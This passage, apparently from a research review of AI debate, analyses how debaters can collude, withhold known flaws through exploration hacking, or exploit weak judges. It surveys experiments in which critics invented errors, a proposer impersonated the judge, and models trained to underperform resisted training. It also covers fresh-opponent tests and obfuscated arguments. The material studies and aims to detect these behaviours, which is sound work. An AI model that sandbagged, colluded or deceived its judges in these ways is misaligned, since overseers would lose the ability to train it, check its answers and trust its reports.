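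The sketch offers much less on this point. Buhl and colleagues note that computers can efficiently find the equilibria of some games simple enough to write out as a table, but they call this weak evidence because debate isn't such a game. They also see a difficulty when a model knows something only as a hunch built up from many examples, because turning the hunch into a step-by-step argument could take an enormous tree of claims.

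They then assume that if training settles in the wrong place, the most likely reason is exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids well-rewarded behaviour. They call this assumption "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank. They have no good evidence against the possibility that training simply gets stuck, as the critic in the example did.

Finally, a developer would need what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't missing large rewards by failing to try things. They say they don't know how to get robust guarantees of this kind and call their absence "a major gap".

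### Exploration hacking

If a debater's responses never include a good objection, the training algorithm gets the same data whether the debater hasn't found the objection or is deliberately avoiding it. More training will probably help a debater that hasn't found it, since it will eventually try the objection by chance, but a debater that is avoiding it may continue to do so.

Exploration hacking lowers a debater's reward, so a debater that does it would have to value something else more, such as keeping its present habits. The zero-sum proof doesn't cover such a debater, and competition is a weak safeguard too. If Alice never raises a certain type of flaw in Bob's answers, Bob wins more often, and nothing in his training pushes him to make her raise it. Both prefer her silence, Bob because it wins him debates and Alice because it protects something she values. This is collusion as defined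 earlier, even though only Alice is holding back and they haven't agreed to anything.

*Exploration Hacking* found that models deliberately trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning. It also found that current frontier models could reason about holding back but did not attempt it on their own. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that weaker judges and longer debates slowed the recovery of abilities that models had been set up to withhold. They ruled out collusion as the reason longer debates had this effect.

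Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that exploration guarantees will require new methods for examining a model's internal workings. But they also suggest keeping one debater fixed, training the other further, and seeing whether the fixed one starts to lose. This test requires only the ability to train a debater.

### The fresh-opponent test

A model's win rate against itself reveals little about how close training came to optimal play. When the two sides have the same role, it averages 50% however well or badly they argue, because each win for one copy is a loss for the other. In the expose-or-silent game, for example, two debaters score 0 each whether they both expose everything or both expose nothing. With fixed roles the win rate could settle elsewhere, say at 60% for the proposer, but that isn't much more informative because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it can stay level while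 both players are still changing.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to bargain over books, hats and balls. In the strictly competitive version of the game, the average self-play score was always zero, so it could not show whether the model was improving. They therefore had each successive model play 100 games against GPT-4. The trained models got better at reaching valid agreements with copies of themselves, but they did not improve against GPT-4.

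An outside opponent is better than none, but even an excellent one can miss an obvious weakness. Picking rock, paper or scissors at random is optimal play, yet it only breaks even against someone who always picks rock. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a small poker game, where a nearly optimal program won only 30% of what the best possible opponent could have won from a weak player.

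The evaluator therefore needs an opponent trained specifically to beat the debater under test. Timbers and colleagues train such an opponent by freezing the other player, so it no longer learns. This turns the game into a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can search for the strategy that does best against the frozen player.

To check whether a critic has been leaving flaws alone, the evaluator should freeze the proposer, since the flaws are in the proposer's solutions. The evaluator then trains a fresh critic against it and compares the two critics' average rewards on a new set of questions. Freezing the original critic and training a fresh proposer tests the other side. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

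| Proposer | Critic | Proposer's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Original | Fresh | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Fresh | Original | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The original critic could have gained at least 0.15 by playing differently, and the original proposer at least 0.05. The pair is therefore at least 0.15 from an equilibrium.

Exploitability is slightly different, because it compares the fresh opponent's reward with what optimal play would allow, which nobody knows. If the proposer's reward under optimal play is v, the frozen proposer falls short of it by v − 0.45, and the frozen critic lets its opponent exceed it by 0.65 − v. These add up to 0.20 whatever v is, so the evaluator can measure the two debaters' combined exploitability without knowing v.

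How well this check works depends on which model serves as the fresh critic. If the evaluator continues training the original critic, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, that critic starts with any habit it already had of staying silent about flaws. A copy of the model from before debate training lacks habits picked up during the run, though it may have older ones. A model from another developer would probably share fewer of these habits, but it has to be capable enough to find the flaws.

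Training a fresh opponent may take about as much compute as a separate training run. A less compute-intensive substitute is to sample many critiques of a fixed solution and keep the one that works best on the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment has used this method to study debate protocols, but it finds only critiques the model would already sometimes write.

### Interpreting the gain

A large gain means the original debater could have earned more reward, however impressive it seemed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. These opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders. KataGo's strong results in ordinary play had given little sign of this weakness, which persisted in versions trained further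 against the attack.

The evaluator still has to find out where the gain comes from. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. In Go, the opponent kept playing until the board was nearly full and won when both sides passed, while AlphaZero kept predicting its own victory until the end. The researchers' best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had forgotten that they were losing positions. This resembles the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared in debate. But human players would have removed the dead stones and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero, so the opponent also exploited the computer's scoring rules.

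In debate, a fresh critic may likewise have found a new way to fool the judge. The evaluator should read the debates that the fresh critic won and the original critic lost, and check whether the fresh critic's objections were sound. If they were, the evaluator should ask the original critic about the same flaws outside the debate. If it readily identifies them, it was probably withholding them during the debate. If it can't, it may never have learned to find them, or it may be hiding them there too.

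A small gain is harder to interpret, because a fresh opponent's gain only sets a minimum on how exploitable the debater is. In two small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate the exact answer, their learned opponents found 93% and 97% of the trained players' exploitability. In chess the method did much worse. The fresh opponent learned to beat an AlphaZero player frozen after 50,000 training steps, but it found nothing to exploit in players frozen after 100,000 steps or more, even though the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program, beat the fully trained player. Timbers and colleagues think the fresh opponent won no games at the start of its training, and so had nothing to learn from.

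Before relying on a small gain, an evaluator can guard against this by training a debater to stay silent about a known type of flaw and seeing whether a fresh opponent learns to expose it. If it doesn't, a small gain against the real debater means very little. It also helps to record how much training the opponent needed. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess player with one obscure weakness and a player who always resigns can be equally exploitable in principle, but the first is much harder to learn to beat.

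Even a capable opponent can fail to detect silence that occurs rarely. If each debate ends in a win or loss and the sides are evenly matched, an evaluator would need about 31,000 debates with each critic for a gain of 0.008 to be two standard errors above zero. The fresh critic would also encounter the relevant flaw in only 1% of its training debates. The evaluator can instead collect or construct questions where the flaw always occurs, and use them both to train the fresh critic and to measure its gain. The gain on those questions would be 0.8, which a few dozen debates would be enough to detect. This works only for types of flaw that the evaluator has thought of.

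Some failures give a fresh critic no gain to measure. The critic earns nothing by raising an objection the judge cannot follow, and it will probably miss a flaw that neither debater is capable of finding.

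## What debate training runs have shown

The debaters trained so far tend to attack too much. Critics object to correct solutions and invent errors, and none of the experiments described here found two debaters protecting each other. Opposed rewards should produce this pattern. But an experiment can detect a critic that knowingly stays silent about an error only if the critic is free to concede, the experimenters know which answers are wrong, and they check separately whether the critic knew too. Few of these experiments met all three conditions.

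### Debaters with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, to argue about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, and the other defended a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo adapted to the task, could read only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's final confidence in its side, so the two rewards added up to 1.

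The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training. The judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not clearly improved judge accuracy.

The debaters showed little sign of helping the judge by refuting each other. Across the training run, the judge was right in 77% of debates, compared with 75% when it read arguments for both sides by models that never saw their opponent's case. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters weren't meaningfully refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit from their refutations. The assigned sides prevented the debaters from conceding, but they could still have left each other's errors unchallenged, and the judge's accuracy might have been about the same.

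### A critic that condemned every solution

In 2026, a research team used reinforcement learning with zero-sum rewards to train debaters on competition mathematics. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard benchmark. In the short version of the game, a proposer chose its own answer and wrote a solution, which a critic then attacked. In the long version, the proposer then replied and the critic had the last word. Each training step used 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

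The team compared debate with two ways of training the proposer alone. One rewarded correct answers directly, which should give the best result. The other rewarded the proposer for convincing the judge with no critic present, which the team expected to work worst. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run, and both versions of debate ended with accuracy between those of the two proposer-only methods. The methods' results no longer differed clearly when the team used the Qwen model itself as the judge, which could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start.

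Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. In the long version, it also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then declare it wrong in its final turn, which the proposer could not answer. After about 50 training steps of the long version, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it was rejecting correct solutions. The same thing happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

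The proposer could keep improving while the judge got worse because the training algorithm compares the eight solutions to the same problem with one another, so a correct solution only has to do better than the wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and half of the eight are correct. The average reward is then 0.125, and correct solutions average 0.2, which is 0.075 higher. Training still favours correct solutions even though the judge rejects most of them.

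This behaviour is the opposite of collusion, in which debaters hide a real flaw and the judge accepts a wrong answer. Here the critic reported flaws that did not exist, the judge rejected right answers, and the critic gained every vote that the proposer lost. The critic's opening agreement also served its own interests, probably because it left the proposer with nothing to rebut. An evaluator who counted concessions only in the first critique would have mistaken this critic for a friendly one.

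A critic that attacks everything may still leave real flaws unmentioned. In the example, a stock complaint gets 95% of wrong solutions rejected, so the critic can gain at most another 0.05 by naming the actual error. It has little incentive to look for the error, or to mention it if it has found it. Counting attacks is therefore a poor way to check whether a critic is withholding flaws.

The team suggests two fixes. The debaters could make their final statements at the same time, which would remove the critic's advantage of speaking last and keep the rewards zero-sum. Or the critic could receive a large penalty whenever the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. Unless the proposer gains what the critic loses, the second fix could backfire in the same way as the penalty for confusion, by discouraging sound objections that are hard to defend.

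Each method was run only once, with one random seed, so the differences between methods could be partly luck. The team also worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the comparison without a critic. It presents the runs as an illustration and doesn't claim that any method is best. The evidence about the critic's behaviour is stronger, because the behaviour appeared with both judges and follows from a rule that rewards the critic only for rejections.

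### A more restrained critic

Kenton and colleagues found a more lasting benefit in the Gemini runs described earlier. The problems were similar to those in a difficult American school competition, and the judge could solve only about 66% of them alone. The researchers compared debate with training a proposer to convince the same judge without a critic.

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
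|---|---|---|
| Proposer and judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Proposer rewarded for correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the worst and best methods, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues pooled the four debate runs, which had different word limits or prompts, after checking that they behaved similarly. Their statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they warn overstates how certain the difference is.

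The difference after the peak matters more than the two extra points. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. For example, 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing debater. With a critic, the proposer did not show these tricks late in training, and its accuracy stayed near the peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

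The critic kept attacking, but its quibbles about the wording of problems seldom won a majority of the votes. The judge did find it convincing when the critic pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped. This relative restraint depended on the word limits, and Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by the critic by default unless something restricts the players. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which reviews these results, also lists preventing exploitation of the judge as an open problem.

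Developers may not need an honest critic, because only the proposer's first answer matters after training. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case whether or not it is a good one, and they say the method is working correctly even when the critic lies. On this view, excessive criticism is harmful only when it stops the judge from rewarding better answers. A critic that stays silent is a more serious problem, because it lets the proposer earn reward for wrong answers.

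It was almost possible to detect silence from the critic in these runs, because the critic could concede and there was an answer key. At the peak, about a quarter of the proposer's solutions were still wrong, and silence would matter in those cases. Kenton and colleagues report that concessions became rare overall, but not how often the critic late in training named the actual error in a wrong solution.

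In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with rewards based on the answer key. Critics rewarded for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. Critics rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change. A critic in ordinary debate training could therefore stop mentioning real errors because doing so changes too few verdicts, even if it isn't colluding with the proposer.

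### Debaters told to mislead the judge

Kenton and colleagues also tried prompting the proposer to give a wrong answer and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, by supporting wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. If both followed their instructions, the proposer would make an error and the critic would support it, so this was close to an experiment on collusion. The researchers used a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words.

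At first, the debaters did roughly what the prompts asked. The proposer made unexplained leaps to wrong answers, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. The critic often missed blatant errors or conceded to flawed mathematics. As training went on, the proposer began to ignore its instruction and solve the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates with ordinary prompts. The critic, however, kept inventing errors, which the judge still accepted.

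We would expect something like this from opposed rewards. Vouching for a wrong solution loses the critic votes, while attacking a correct one earns them, so training discourages only the first half of the critic's instruction. The evidence would be stronger if Kenton and colleagues had reported how often the trained critic still vouched for wrong solutions.

The result also does not show that competition was needed to break up the plan. A proposer with the same bad instruction but no opponent also learned to ignore it, because correct solutions were the easier way to convince the judge. An instruction in a prompt is also easier to train away than a goal the model already has. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave testing debaters with learned misaligned behaviour to later work.

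Kenton and colleagues base their case against collusion partly on where training starts. Their post says that AI systems which are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude" in a debate, so they start with models that are not misaligned enough to do so and aim to train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion". This plan is reasonable, but it assumes that the starting model does not collude, which the experiments did not test.

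### Whether the critic needs training

Competition between debaters can hardly explain the benefits of debate if an untrained critic works just as well. Arcadia Alignment looked into this without updating any model's weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. It then imitated training by selecting the samples that did best with the judge. The score was the judge's estimated probability that the solution was correct. The proposer tried to raise this score and the critic tried to lower it, so the game was zero-sum.

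The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions involved programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, solutions selected by the judge's score alone were more convincing but less accurate. Adding one ordinary critique removed this effect. Selecting the strongest of ten critiques added almost nothing to average accuracy. The margins of error were too wide to rule out a small benefit, and Arcadia Alignment says the question remains open.

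Better critiques did help on some questions. One programming solution used a wrong formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A critic worked out a small case and got 6, which matched the formula, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic got 4 for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to 0%. The right value is 5, so the second critic exposed a real error through a mistaken calculation. The first critic argued just as hard against the solution but failed because of its arithmetic.

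The critics could not have stayed silent here, because the prompts forbade them to concede. They also could not reason privately, so they sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, which may have made the judge suspicious of the real one.

Kenton and colleagues got a different result in preliminary runs, where fixed critics did no better than no critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works across many questions, which selecting among samples can't do, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter such a trick. If a fixed critic proved good enough, a developer could leave it untrained, and debate training could not teach it to withhold criticism. But the zero-sum argument would not cover that critic either, because it would have no reward to lose.

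### Prover-estimator debate with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested prover-estimator debate, which is designed to stop debaters from hiding flaws in complicated arguments. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses one to examine further, ideally one on which the estimator is badly wrong. This continues until the claim is simple enough to check.

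The experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger commercial models checked the final claims by majority vote. The estimator learned to minimise the squared error of its probabilities, so a guess of 0.5 about a true claim gave a squared error of 0.25. The prover received reward for exposing the estimator's errors and for breaking claims down in ways that led to correct answers. Because these two rewards did not add up to a fixed total, the experiment could not test the zero-sum argument directly.

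The estimator's probabilities did not reliably become more accurate, and the prover did not reliably learn to find the remaining errors, as would have happened if the debaters had followed their incentives. In the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy wavered around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near one half at every level, and the prover produced smaller claims only loosely related to the original.

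Guan and Hou describe this as a structural mismatch between incentives and learning, and say that the agents settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or carried no information. The measurements support a more modest conclusion, that the prover seems to have learned very little of any kind, because a standard measure of how far it had moved from its starting behaviour stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou acknowledge that small models, shallow debates and noisy checking probably contributed. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days.

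The experiment still shows the risk of inferring a model's behaviour from its reward rule. An evaluator who saw a prover fail to exploit an obvious mistake might suspect it of deliberately sparing the estimator, when in fact training had barely changed the prover.

### Critics that endorse wrong answers

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let critics freely agree with the proposer. They used existing models without training them to debate. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and another copy said whether it was right. The judge ruled only on the solution, so if the critic agreed with the proposer, both could win or both could lose. The study tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, three on 976 programming problems and two on 120 abstract puzzles.

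The judge's score, from 0 to 100, measured how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions. Hearing a critic as well as the proposer, rather than the proposer alone, raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. One of the gains shrank from 14 points to about 7 when the judge had a simpler prompt. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

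The critics' mistakes are more relevant to silence. Most were endorsements of wrong solutions rather than invented objections, the reverse of the pattern in trained critics. The models may simply have a habit of agreeing, which the reward for winning removes. Different tasks and models could also explain the difference, since nobody ran both kinds of critic under the same conditions.

A critic that endorses a wrong solution can easily persuade the judge. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge adopted many of the critic's mistakes along with its insights. In another pairing, adding a critic made the judge much less likely to check the solution for itself. The share of its correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%.

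Elasky and colleagues could count these endorsements because they knew the right answers. But they had no separate measure of what the critic knew, so they could not tell whether it had missed a flaw or had noticed the flaw and left it out.

### Critics that knew the answer

Brown and colleagues did make that distinction. In the first of two experiments, they started with a critic they had trained to accept false answers on one subject. They used only questions the critic could answer correctly when asked directly, so if it accepted a false answer, it had almost certainly failed to say something it knew.

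Reinforcement learning gradually taught the critic to speak up, but more slowly with weaker judges. Even when the judge penalised the critic every time it stayed silent, the critic was still improving when training ended. Critics without the habit of staying silent reached their best performance much earlier. The opponent never changed, and the critic was rewarded for a correct verdict rather than for beating the opponent. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to remove silence that is already known, but it does not show whether two debaters would develop it together.

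Their second experiment used zero-sum self-play, with both debaters instructed to underperform on one topic and behave normally on the others. The debaters improved more slowly on that topic, but they also agreed with each other less often there than on other topics, and the judges usually penalised attempts to collude. Brown and colleagues concluded that the slower improvement, which at first looked like successful collusion, occurred because what the debaters learned on other topics had stopped carrying over to this one. When they drew half of the training questions from this topic, performance on it recovered as quickly as on the rest.

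So two debaters explicitly told to fail together did not manage to cooperate. This supports the zero-sum argument a little, though these were small models that followed their instructions badly. It also shows that slow improvement on a sensitive topic does not by itself establish collusion, so an evaluator has to look at what the debaters did.

### How much the absence of collusion proves

The experiments differ a great deal in whether they could have revealed a known flaw that went unmentioned.

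| Experiment | Trained the debaters? | Could the critic concede? | Checked what the critic knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen on competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only through separately trained critics |
| Arcadia Alignment | No, selected samples | No | No |
| Guan and Hou | Yes, with little effect | No critic; the estimator gave probabilities | No |
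| Elasky and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Brown and colleagues, first experiment | Critic only | Yes | Yes |
| Brown and colleagues, second experiment | Yes | Yes | No |

None of these teams ran the full fresh-opponent test, so even for the models in these experiments, nobody knows how much reward the critics gave up by not pointing out real flaws.

The missing measurement would be fairly easy to make wherever an answer key exists. An evaluator could take 1,000 wrong solutions from the end of a training run and ask the trained critic about each one outside the debate. Suppose the critic correctly identifies the flaw in 600 of them, but named it in only 540 of those 600 debates. It then left out 60 flaws that it could identify. The evaluator can check whether the judge would have responded to those flaws and whether they appear in the critic's private reasoning. The 400 flaws that the critic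 could not identify are a separate problem.

Even if a critic reported the flaw in all 300 debates of such a check where it knew of one, an evaluator could only be 95% confident that it stays silent in fewer than about 1% of similar debates. That figure applies only to the same model and the same kinds of question and flaw.

Extrapolating from these models to much stronger ones is also hard. The trained debaters ranged from 1 billion parameters to a mid-sized Gemini model, all far behind the best systems of late 2026, and they argued mostly about mathematics, stories and multiple-choice questions. A stronger debater might attack real flaws more effectively, which would put an opponent that stayed silent at a greater disadvantage. It might also be better at recognising when silence serves some other aim, and at hiding what it knows when an evaluator asks. Apart from the debaters instructed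 to mislead or underperform, these models had no known reason to want the judge to be wrong. Because they had little reason to do anything but compete, their competitive behaviour is only weak evidence about how debaters would behave if they had something to gain from losing.

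## When neither debater can find the flaw

Two debaters who are both trying their hardest to win can still leave a flaw unmentioned when neither knows where it is. Researchers at OpenAI ran into this problem when they had people debate each other, before anyone had trained AI debaters on hard questions.

### Debates about physics puzzles

*Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran in the second half of 2019. A typical question was how the water level in a container changes, if at all, when a floating ice cube with a big air bubble inside melts. Both debaters understood the physics, but only one honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges without their expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

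At first, the dishonest debaters won by dodging questions. The team then made each round focus on a single claim from the round before, and the dishonest debaters began exploiting ambiguous words. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The debater could pick either meaning, depending on which half of the argument was attacked.

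Cross-examination largely deals with this trick. A debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The copy has to say what "the iceberg" means without knowing which answer will be convenient. If the opponent later says something different, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

But cross-examination only exposes a debater that contradicts itself. If a debater has a fixed argument and doesn't know which step is wrong, all its copies will give the same answers. The honest debater finds no contradiction and still has to guess which step to attack.

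Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. She was sure that, without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, she couldn't find the flaw in that argument. She could hardly have been colluding, since she didn't know the flaw in either role.

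### How to hide an error from yourself

A year later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described a general method for constructing such arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but finding them is so hard that cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors by choosing a number X and asserting that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the factors.

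A debater can do the same in logic. To defend a false claim F, it picks some unrelated statement A that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Logicians count an if-then statement as true whenever its first half is false. So if A is false, only the first assertion is false, and if A is true, only the second is. The debater can split each assertion into two in a similar way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of assertions and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and the debater doesn't know which one is false.

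Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. That is worrying, but it is evidence only about what skilled people can construct on purpose. Barnes said the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. It is also unclear how often AI debaters would learn to make such arguments in training, especially if simpler tricks work on the judge.

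### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold for the conclusion to follow. One step is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may ask the judge to check one step. If it picks at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the dishonest debater scores an average of 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998 per debate. Even if the same argument came up in 1,000 separate debates, there would be a 37% chance that nobody found the flaw. The judge could check all 1,000 steps, but would then no longer need the debate.

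The honest debater can still object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. Checking some of the steps probably won't help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because almost every step in the flawed one is correct too. If the judge accepts the vague objection, they will reject many true conclusions. If they ignore it, they will accept false ones, and debaters will have no incentive to keep making the objection and may stop mentioning the problem altogether.

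When neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, the judge sees the same silence as under collusion. But the debaters haven't agreed to stay silent, and the honest one would point out the false step if it could. Zero-sum rewards encourage debaters to say what they know, which doesn't help when neither knows where the flaw is. So these rewards can't remove obfuscated arguments, and may even encourage them, because a debater defending a false conclusion can win with one.

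An obfuscated argument therefore gives an evaluator no reason to conclude that the rewards failed to prevent collusion. The evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a flaw was too hard to find when a debater knew where it was and stayed silent.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes a game in which nobody has to locate the flaw. The prover and the estimator play it as follows:

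1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that it is right.
2. The prover breaks the claim under discussion into a few smaller claims. It also bets on whether the estimator's last probability was too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These probabilities imply a new probability for the larger claim. The prover gains if the figure has moved in the direction it bet on, and loses if it has moved the other way.
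5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the game returns to step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, the human judge decides whether it is true, which settles the last bet.

For example, the estimator might give a claim a probability of 0.9, and the prover might bet that this is too high. If the estimator's next probabilities imply 0.6, the prover gains 0.3 on average, times a weight for that round. If they imply 0.95, it loses 0.05 times the weight. The prover also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator thinks its answer is probably right.

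The game is strictly zero-sum by definition, with the prover receiving some payoff V and the estimator receiving −V. The summary of the rules includes the opening reward only for the prover, but the proofs also subtract it from the estimator's payoff. Code that omitted this subtraction would make the game no longer zero-sum. Guan and Hou's experiment departed from zero-sum rewards in a different way, by training the two models on separate objectives.

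Now suppose the prover uses the 1,000-step argument, split into ten parts of 100 steps each. The estimator correctly gives the conclusion a probability of 0 but can't tell which part contains the error, so it gives each part a probability of 0.9 and specifies that exactly one is false. This is consistent with its first answer, so the prover gains nothing by betting. The prover then picks a part and splits it into ten groups of ten steps. The estimator gives each group 0.99, and in the next round it gives each single step 0.999. These probabilities are also consistent with the earlier ones.

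Finally, the judge checks one step. If the prover bets that 0.999 is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one, so it breaks even on average, as it does if it bets the other way. The opening reward is zero because the estimator gave the prover's answer no chance of being right. An argument that won 99.9% of ordinary debates now earns nothing on average, although the estimator never found the false step.

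More generally, the estimator needs probabilities whose errors the prover cannot predict. The paper proves that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, as long as each round has few smaller claims. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so a real version would split each argument into only a few parts.

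The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting any error the prover could exploit. Developers can't build it this way because the corrections require knowing the right answers in advance, so training would have to find a good estimator without them. The paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its current arguments.

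### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest prover must also be able to win, but the estimator's uncertainty makes this hard. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true. A dishonest estimator can still give each step a 0.999 probability of being true and claim that one of them is false, which would make the conclusion false. Its estimate for any single step is off by only 0.001, so the prover gains almost nothing by exposing the error.

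The game therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cannot cause a large error about the whole. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in each of the estimates for the smaller claims lead to an error of at most ρ × ε in the estimate for the larger claim. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects that error.

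If two thirds of published studies support a certain drug, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion that most studies support the drug has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. In the 1,000-step argument, any single error defeats the conclusion, so ρ is 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

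Instability also increases the number of debates a developer needs to run to get a useful training signal, to roughly ρ^d for d rounds of splitting. With three rounds and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 debates. If every round consists of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10 and three rounds require about 1,000 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

The paper's guarantee against false answers does not depend on stability, so a lying prover cannot gain from unstable arguments. However, a prover with only unstable arguments for a true answer may go unrewarded. Failing to reward a true answer is safer than rewarding a false one, but it could rule out a lot of useful work. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the honest arguments were also long chains, and judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano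 believe that many important decisions have no supporting argument short enough or robust enough to check this way.

Different kinds of claim might need different methods. Software can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a 1,000-step proof is no obstacle. Prover-estimator debate could handle claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Nobody has shown that most questions can be divided this way.

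The paper suggests that a developer can use the prover's average payoff to tell whether training succeeded. This is reasonable if the estimator plays nearly as well as it can. But a poorly trained estimator, or one that loses on purpose, would also raise the prover's payoff, so the developer would need to train a fresh estimator against the same prover before trusting that average.

### Letting the opponent check at random

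*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. If he doesn't object, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that claim. A human checks the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

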